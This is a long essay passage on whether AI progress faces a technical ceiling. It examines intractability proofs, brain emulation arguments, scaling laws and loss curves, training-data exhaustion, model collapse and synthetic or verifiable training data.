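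Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper also disputes the evidence from test scores. Leading models had scored above 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, but OpenAI found signs that some of the solutions had leaked into models' training data. When SWE-bench Pro came out in 2025, designed to prevent such leaks, comparable models scored about 23 per cent on it. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer problems were also longer and harder, and that flawed tests don't prove their thesis. But they expect tests on genuinely new material to show that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training data. If that is true, a score of 23 per cent is surprisingly high.

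### A theorem about learning from people

The most precise of the claimed proofs comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They allow that human thought may be a form of computation, and so that a program with human-like behaviour could exist. But they claim that nobody could find such a program by training on examples of human behaviour, because the task is "intractable".

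A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows so fast with the problem's size that large cases can't be solved in practice. For example, one method might take n³ steps to solve a problem of size n, and another 2ⁿ. At n = 10, the first takes 1,000 steps and the second 1,024. At n = 100, the first takes a million steps, which a laptop completes almost at once, while the second takes about 10³⁰, which would keep a supercomputer doing a billion billion steps a second busy for 40,000 years. Making the computer a thousand times faster would raise the largest n that the second method could handle in the same time by only about ten. If making human-like AI were intractable, thousands of years of better hardware would hardly help, so a proof of intractability is the kind of result that a defender of the technical plateau needs.

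Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each one pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it, and the data contain no errors. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that satisfies

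Pr[A(s) is a human-like behaviour] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |Bₛ| is the number that would be human-like in situation s, and n measures the amount of information needed to describe a situation. If 2 behaviours out of 10 would be human-like, a random choice succeeds with probability 0.2. Dr Ingenia's program has to beat that by a margin ε(n), which may be small but must not shrink too quickly as n grows. She needs only a non-negligible chance of producing such a program. Van Rooij and colleagues call her task AI-by-Learning.

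To prove it intractable, they link it to an abstract problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of n ones and zeros, each string labelled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, on the standard assumption that no fast method solves every problem of a class known as NP-hard.

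Now suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a "situation" and its label as the "behaviour". She would run the method many times, test each program on fresh strings and keep the best. If that program clearly beat guessing, a perfect predictor must exist, and if it didn't, there is almost certainly none. She would then have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so she can't have had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI made in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like until someone tests it rigorously.

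In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) found the flaw in the link between the two problems. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw samples quickly. A method that learned human behaviour might fail completely on the labelled strings of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there would be no contradiction. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves write that Perfect-vs-Chance has no special connection to human cognition.

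Guerzhoy shows that every step of the proof still goes through if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The proof would then imply that no computer can learn to classify those photographs, which computers have done since 2012. The same steps would even show that a computer can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Similarly, people can solve newspaper sudokus even though solving sudokus of every possible size is NP-hard.

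The theorem is thus about the worst case, and human behaviour may be nothing like it. For example, no fast learner can learn certain distributions in which a cryptographic function scrambles the link between situation and response. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, for instance, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language. A learning method can exploit structure through its "inductive bias", a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Image-recognition networks succeeded partly because their design suited the structure of natural images.

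Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour must contain some unlearnable parts, because people can carry out algorithms, including scrambling ones. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that the behaviour would be easier to learn for a learner who could see the intermediate steps. If the data left out the secret key to a code, neither a learner nor another person could predict the coded messages. A successful repair would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and a proof that the particular distribution it describes is hard to learn. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that such a repair is impossible, or that he has shown human behaviour to be learnable.

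There is some evidence that much of it is. Pretraining is a version of Dr Ingenia's task, in which the situation is a passage of text and the behaviour is the next word that a person wrote. Language models choose among tens of thousands of possible tokens, and on text they have never seen they do far better than chance. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complicated, and van Rooij and colleagues could say that the models will fail in more complicated situations. But the models' success is hard to reconcile with the idea that human behaviour is a worst case.

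Children are further evidence that human behaviour can be learned. Within a few years, a child born anywhere learns the local language and customs from a limited number of examples. Evolution has given children's brains a strong inductive bias for this task, but that supports Guerzhoy's point that such a bias can make the learning possible. If the theorem applied to human behaviour and to every feasible way of learning it, children couldn't grow up to be like the adults around them.

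### The brain as proof that human-level intelligence is possible

All three proofs conflict in some way with the existence of human brains, which are, as far as anyone can tell, made of matter that obeys the laws of physics. Those laws therefore cannot forbid a physical system with human-level intelligence.

Chalmers turns this observation into an argument that people will build such a system:

1. The human brain is a machine.
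2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI of at least human level.
4. So there will be AI of at least human level before long, unless something prevents people from using their capacity.

He uses "machine" to mean a system of parts that behave and interact according to laws, as the heart and kidneys do. To "emulate" the brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries, well inside the time frame of the survival stories. The exception in the last line covers disasters, loss of interest and deliberate prevention, such as a ban, but not scientific barriers. If the argument works, it therefore rules out any technical plateau below the human level.

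One could deny the first premise by holding that a non-physical mind intervenes in the brain's activity. Chalmers has sympathy for some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence for this strong form. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block would object to the third premise, because they think an emulation might behave like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers avoids the dispute by defining intelligence by behaviour alone. This is the right definition for judging the threat to humanity, because a system that produces a brilliant general's plans is just as dangerous whether or not it understands them.

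The second premise needs the most defence. Chalmers supports it with the claim that computers can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and with the steady progress of biology. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the first claim, in its strong form, is an unproved conjecture about physics. Even if it is true, they argue, simulating a brain particle by particle would require specifying the state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings that constantly affect them, and no one can measure all of that. They add that even a perfect simulation would only reproduce the course of one brain and couldn't predict an open world.

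The measurement problem is a good objection to copying a brain exactly, but Chalmers only needs a simulation that behaves approximately like the brain. Two people's brains differ in many details and both are intelligent, so most of the details can't be essential. Nobody yet knows which details are essential, or whether simulating neurons and their connections would capture enough of them. A simulation wouldn't need to predict the open world, because the original brain can't either.

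Chalmers's second argument doesn't require anyone to copy a brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. This argument is weaker than it looks, because evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too long and complicated to repeat. We can't infer from our own existence how much luck it took, because however rarely intelligence evolves, we could only find ourselves on a planet where it did.

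The brain shows that a design for human-level intelligence exists, but not that people will find another one or learn to copy this one, or that an artificial version would be affordable. The brain needs very little energy, but simulating it on different hardware might take vastly more. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, although he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

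The brain's existence also doesn't show that intelligence far above the human level is possible. Emulation is a poor way to get there, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Chalmers's argument therefore depends on a method that people can keep improving, such as a learning algorithm, and he thinks that work on emulations would help them find one. He also considers it unlikely that evolution has recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. This is plausible, since the birth canal limited the brain's size and the food supply limited its energy use, but it isn't proven. If he is wrong and human ability is the limit, people could still run emulated brains on faster hardware or in large groups.

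## Do scaling laws point to a ceiling?

The human brain proves that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but developers still have to find a way to build it that they can afford. The best forecasts for the method behind today's language models come from scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, training data and compute. People who expect rapid progress cite these laws because loss has kept falling much as the laws predicted. Sceptics can also cite them, because the best-known one includes a minimum that loss never falls below, and each step towards that minimum takes far more compute than the last.

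### The formula and where it came from

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published that formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters are constants. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. The constants that best matched the results were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

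The term A/Nᵃ is a penalty for size, because a small model has too few parameters to capture every pattern in the text. The term B/Dᵇ is a penalty for limited data, because a model is less accurate on patterns that are rare or missing in its training text. Both penalties shrink slowly as the model and its training text grow. Doubling the parameters removes about 21 per cent of the size penalty, and doubling the text removes about 18 per cent of the data penalty.

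E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become, because some of what people write is unpredictable. No person or model can reliably predict the digits that follow "The winning ticket was number". Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the loss of an ideal predictor, one that has learned everything there is to learn about the text but still can't predict the writer's free choices.

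An earlier law had no such term. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found that loss fell smoothly as model size, data and compute increased, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They acknowledged that the curve would have to flatten before loss reached zero, but they saw no sign of flattening. With ten times the compute, they recommended training a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text.

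Developers trained very large models on fairly little text. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that this was a mistake and that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on most of their tests. Their formula gives Gopher a loss of about 1.99, of which 0.25 comes from limited data and only 0.05 from limited size. It gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, with 0.16 from limited data and 0.08 from limited size.

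For two years, developers accepted lower returns to compute than they could have had, because they divided it badly between parameters and training text. A scaling law describes the results of scaling up one particular training recipe, and developers can change the recipe.

### What a hundred times the compute buys

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D steps of arithmetic. If a developer makes both the model and the training text ten times larger, the compute rises a hundredfold. The table starts from Chinchilla and applies this tenfold increase twice. Its last column uses corrected constants from a later replication.

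| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| A hundred times both | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| No limit on either | – | – | – | 1.69 | 1.82 |

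With the 2022 constants, the first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.12 and the next lowers it by 0.06. Each increase roughly halves the distance to the floor. The model in the third row would need about six times the compute that reportedly went into GPT-6 Astra, and its loss would still be only 0.19 lower than Chinchilla's.

The corrected constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), in which Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the original data from a chart and found that the published constants did not fit it well. Their fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. This raises the floor by 0.13, slightly more than the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute under the old constants. Researchers have only inferred the floor, by extending a curve far beyond the models they trained, the largest of which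 had about 16 billion parameters. Estimates of how close today's models are to it are therefore unreliable.

The philosopher Toby Ord drew attention to these poor returns in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). In the 2020 law, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. Ord argues that progress looked impressive because companies were increasing their spending at an extraordinary rate, and that equal gains will cost more and more. He has since extended the argument from training models to using them, noting that some now cost nearly as much per hour as a human worker.

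This is a serious argument for an eventual slowdown, since chips, energy and money are limited and no company can keep multiplying its spending by a hundred. It is a weaker argument for a ceiling, because it assumes that model designs and training data don't improve. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured how much they had improved. The study paired published model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public training texts from each year, trained small models on the combinations and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave the same results with 12 times less compute, and better designs with 3.7 times less. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 44.

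Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a hundred-millionth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute, and they warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models. They also think better designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs workable. Even so, a developer who had kept to the 2019 recipe would have had a much worse scaling curve than the field did. Further gains of this kind depend partly on whether developers can find or make more good text.

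### Why a floor on loss is not a ceiling on ability

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with difficult thought. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a model improves from giving the right answer a probability of 1 per cent to giving it 90 per cent. The model now solves most hard problems instead of almost none, but its loss has fallen by only (ln 0.90 − ln 0.01)/1000, or about 0.0045. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower the loss by the same amount, which is less than a twentieth of the gain from the first hundredfold increase in the table.

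The scale also has no point that marks human ability. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, which could not do most human jobs. Since a model can beat people at prediction while remaining far behind them at almost everything else, its distance from the floor reveals little about its distance from human ability. A predictor that reached the floor might be vastly more capable than any person. For instance, to predict the next line of a mathematical proof as well as possible, it would have to be able to work out how the proof continues.

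Researchers have long disagreed about how loss translates into ability, in a debate about "emergence". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It argued that these abilities could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets credit only when all ten are right, its score is its accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power. As accuracy per step rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, the score goes from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent. Steady improvement looks sudden because the test gives no credit for partial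 success.

Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about many of those tests, but sudden changes still matter because real tasks often require all ten steps to go right. A plan to break into a computer network fails if step seven goes wrong, so a smooth gain in reliability can turn a harmless system into a dangerous one over a fairly short stretch of the loss curve. Anyone arguing for a plateau would have to show that no such stretch remains before the curve reaches its floor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, said of OpenAI's published curve that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

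### Reports of a wall

By late 2024 some people in the industry thought the returns to pretraining had already become too small. The Information reported in November that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At a conference in December he predicted that pretraining in its familiar form would end, because there is only one internet to train on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "there is no wall."

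OpenAI released Orion, its largest model at the time, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, yet the new model did much worse on competition mathematics than a cheaper OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Many observers thought this confirmed the reports.

A panel of experts reached a similar view in November 2026, in the third report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which assesses the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but thinks new, high-quality data is running short and the compute for leading models has become too expensive. The panel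 expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

That is a forecast that developers will change methods, so even if correct, it gives little support to the idea of a technical plateau. The panel also warned that its report would be out of date by the time people read it. Twelve days after publication, OpenAI released figures directly relevant to the claim about scaling.

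### OpenAI's loss figures

Pachocki's essay gives the loss, after pretraining alone, of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its internal code that it had kept out of the training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

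These numbers are far below Hoffmann and colleagues' floor of 1.69, but they don't contradict it, because code is more predictable than prose and the companies divide text into tokens differently. Each dataset has its own floor, and nobody has published one for OpenAI's code dataset. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent. At 0.91 this rises to 40 per cent, and at 0.76 to 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50 per cent.

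In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times faster. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken OpenAI about 2.7 years at the earlier rate, but would take less than five months at the later one.

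The rapid fall in loss in 2026 is hard to explain if pretraining had hit a wall in 2024. Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase, reads the same figures as showing that GPT-4.5 had a loss similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. So scaling had lowered the loss, and GPT-4.5 predicted text considerably better than GPT-4. The customers it disappointed were comparing it with reasoning models, whose advantage came from training after pretraining.

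The exact shape of the curve is uncertain for several reasons. The ratio of seven depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's estimates range from about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The sample of code is small, as OpenAI admits, and Ord suspects that the bend is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer puts more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and unless OpenAI corrected for this, the later models look worse than they are. Progress from 2023 to 2025 would then have been less flat than it appears, and the acceleration in 2026 less dramatic.

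*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had, by common account, failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it completed a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply the improvements it had saved up and quickly train larger models on hardware it already had. In that case the steep line reflects a company catching up, and it will flatten once those improvements are used up. AI systems that help with research may also have contributed.

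Anthropic's figures fit the idea of a backlog fairly well. The company published its loss curve on 4 December, and METR found that its loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so nobody can compare their loss levels. But if Anthropic's pretraining improved steadily through the years of the supposed wall, the stall was probably a problem at OpenAI and not a limit of the method.

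Both curves plot loss against dates, so neither directly tests a scaling law, which relates loss to parameters, data and compute. Raschka, who thinks pretraining never plateaued but merely became boring, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If OpenAI's compute rose very steeply in 2026, the fast decline in loss could fit the old formula exactly, with the same diminishing returns. If compute rose only modestly, OpenAI must have found a better training recipe.

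### Gains that loss doesn't register

Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's curve in reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll's account of his argument, large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss.

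Two of OpenAI's models show how large the omission can be. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The scores are on the scale of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5 scores 150. So OpenAI gained about a generation of progress with hardly any improvement in prediction.

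Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each trend predicted later results. On three of the measures, progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models brought an immediate jump, followed by improvement at two to three times the earlier rate, even though OpenAI's loss was almost flat during this period.

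The speed-up may not extend to every kind of work. All three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check answers automatically. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of data on it from before the reasoning models.

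Reinforcement learning could also speed up progress only once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's rate of improvement on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024 and then stayed constant. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If each company gets one doubling when it adopts large-scale reinforcement learning, the technique doesn't imply ever-faster progress, but steady improvement at the doubled rate would still be far from a plateau.

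In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR showed a break in trend at the same time. METR researchers suggested an explanation in a preliminary note on 5 December, summarised by Techkoll. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much use they make of a long answer, where they can work through a problem token by token. Improvement in either can raise benchmark scores, and OpenAI seems to have relied on them in different proportions at different times. This tentative hypothesis would explain why overall progress stayed fairly regular while its main source changed. It would also mean that AI as a whole did not start improving seven times faster when loss began to fall seven times faster.

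### Do scaling laws show that AGI is near?

Cappelen and colleagues cite scaling laws as part of their evidence that AGI is close. The laws have an impressive forecasting record. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss before training finished, using runs with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. A formula that predicts this accurately describes a real pattern in how these models learn.

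But the formula forecasts loss, and it can't give a date for AGI because nobody knows what loss AGI requires. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an informed guess about where the next abilities will appear, not derived from any law. The formula also implies that each equal improvement takes more compute than the last, which on its own is a reason to expect AGI later rather than sooner. And since 2024 much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning, which the laws of 2020 and 2022 don't cover. Cappelen and colleagues would do better to rely on what models can do now, and how fast that is changing, than on scaling laws.

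They could give up this argument without much weakening their case against the technical plateau. The plateau has to last for thousands of years, so their case doesn't need AGI to be near. The plateau would be more plausible if loss levelled off as compute increased, well above what the formula predicts, at several companies with enough data and money, and if reinforcement learning also stopped producing gains. Even that would be evidence of a ceiling only for language models trained in roughly the present way.

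## Will AI run out of training data?

Under the scaling law, the penalty for limited data keeps shrinking only while developers can find more text. Most of their text comes from the public web, which holds a limited amount. Defenders of the technical plateau sometimes argue that this supply will run out and that text generated by models can't replace it.

### How much text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the best-known estimate and revised it in 2024. Nobody can count every word on the web, so they multiplied averages:

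tokens = web pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

Google's index holds roughly 250 billion pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the indexed web holds some 440 trillion tokens. All three inputs are uncertain, and when Villalobos and colleagues combined the ranges, they got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

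Much of this text is junk. Epoch AI judged from filtering experiments that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of the deduplicated text without much harm to the model. But a model can train on the same text several times. *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI's summary of the revised study, accounts for both quality and repetition and puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

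Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a single training run would use the whole stock of text in 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032. The run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 50 times the compute reportedly used for GPT-6 Astra. The forecast assumes that developers balance model size and text to get the best model for their compute. Many prefer to train a smaller model on more text, because it is cheaper to run. If they use five times as much text per parameter, the date moves to 2027.

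The 2022 version of the study predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality, partly because it relied heavily on books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than such collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for repeated training on the same text raised it again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a figure of about 10 trillion, but this is not a hard limit, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

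For a year after that, the revised forecast was almost exactly right. Epoch AI's table of training sets shows that Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, 2.4 times as many as Llama 3 a year earlier. Another year of the same growth would have meant about 86 trillion, but the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion. The table lists 150 trillion for one OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, but this figure is probably an inference from the model's training compute. A smaller model released on the same day has only 23 trillion.

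Published training sets therefore seem to have stopped growing, at least for now. Good text may be getting scarce, or developers may get more from better text and reinforcement learning than from more text. The largest American companies mostly keep their figures secret, so it is hard to tell. Whatever the reason, OpenAI's loss still fell quickly in 2026.

### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much a model gains from repeated text. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. One model read 44 billion tokens four times, and its loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of an equally large model that read 178 billion different tokens once. The gains from repetition then faded, and they fitted a formula to the decline:

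D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first reading, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. D′ is the amount of new text that would be as useful for training as the repeated text. The table applies the formula to 100 trillion usable tokens, near the middle of the range implied by Villalobos and colleagues' figures (10 to 40 per cent of 510 trillion).

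| Times the model reads the text | Tokens processed | Worth in new tokens | Compared with DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 trillion | 100 trillion | 3 times |
| 4 | 400 trillion | 372 trillion | 11 times |
| 16 | 1,600 trillion | 1,050 trillion | 32 times |
| No limit | – | 1,600 trillion | 48 times |

If training sets started growing 2.4-fold a year again from DeepSeek-V4's level, reading the text four times would cover less than three years of growth, and rereading it without limit would cover about four and a half. Muennighoff and colleagues found that extra parameters lose their value even faster than repeated tokens, so repetition is also less useful for models that are very large for the amount of text they train on.

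### Model collapse

The other half of the argument is that models can't learn from text that models write. Cappelen and colleagues cite an early version of *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, Nature, 2024) to support this. "Model collapse" is the decline of a model trained repeatedly on the outputs of earlier models.

When models learn from the output of earlier models, rare things disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 mentions a certain bird, and a model learns from a random sample of 10,000 sentences. The chance that the bird is missing from the sample is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 per cent. If it is missing, a model that copied the sample's frequencies perfectly would never write about the bird, and neither would any model that learned only from its output. If the bird does appear in the first sample, it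 runs a similar risk in the next, which is drawn from the first model's output. About half of all things this rare will be gone after two generations, and nearly three-quarters after five. Something that appears in one sentence in a hundred is almost certain to survive each time.

Real models make further errors. A network may be too simple to represent the data, or training may settle on poor parameter values. The next model learns these errors as if they were facts about the world and adds its own. In the late stage of collapse, the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

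Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Training it further on Wikipedia articles cut its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. The model then wrote a continuation for every passage in the articles, the next model was trained on those continuations, and so on. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model wrote something muddled about churches. The model nine generations later listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation was also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

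In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that developers don't throw away their old data whenever they get new data. The team trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write a new collection. When the new stories replaced the old ones, loss rose from one generation to the next. When the new stories were added to the old, loss stayed the same or fell. Loss also rose, though more slowly, when the models trained on an equally big collection of purely synthetic stories, so the size of the collection didn't fully explain the benefit of keeping the old stories.

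They also proved a version of this result for linear models, which fit straight-line relationships. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, every generation adds the same amount of error (1 + 1 + 1 + …), so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller share of the whole, and the bound on the total error grows as 1 + ¼ + ⅑ + …, which never exceeds about 1.64.

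This result is a good answer to the claim that synthetic text must ruin future models, but it doesn't show that synthetic text is harmless. The largest language model tested had only 125 million parameters. In a similar test with pictures of faces, error kept rising slowly even when the original pictures stayed in the training data, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Part of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the reply, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one experiment, error doubled and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same chart as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues think the catastrophic versions are easy to avoid, but they take the loss of rare cases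 seriously.

That loss may be slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that, in a simple model of word frequencies, the number of generations before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. Less is known about the real web, where models from many companies learn from one another's output. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) found little research on the long-term effects of this.

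Developers already use synthetic text on a large scale. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built for Korean, a language with far less good text than English. The model's developers used 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens, and the synthetic share reached 64 per cent late in training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models and a training collection with about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. The largest model matched or beat strong open models on many programming and office tasks but was weaker at expert-level science. DeepSeek filters mass-produced machine text out of its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse.

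So models can learn a great deal from synthetic text. But the Solar developers generated theirs with existing models, and a new model can catch up with those models this way without showing that any model can surpass them. Surpassing them requires training on information they didn't have.

### Answers that a computer can check

One source of new information is a test that separates good outputs from bad ones. If a model solves a hard mathematics problem once in a hundred attempts, a thousand attempts will produce about ten correct solutions that reinforcement learning can reward, with no person writing any of them. In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself, and the rules of the game determine the winner. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, without studying human games.

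This method needs a reliable way to check answers, and the model must sometimes succeed, or there is nothing to reward. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that in creative writing, strategic planning and forming scientific hypotheses, where checking is hard or impossible, errors in synthetic data could compound until the model collapses. To address this, DeepSeek has the model grade its own answers against written criteria, guided by a small number of human judgements. Because the same network writes and grades the answers, it is likely to miss the same kinds of errors in both roles. Researchers are still exploring the use of separate models trained as checkers, according to the *Safety Report*.

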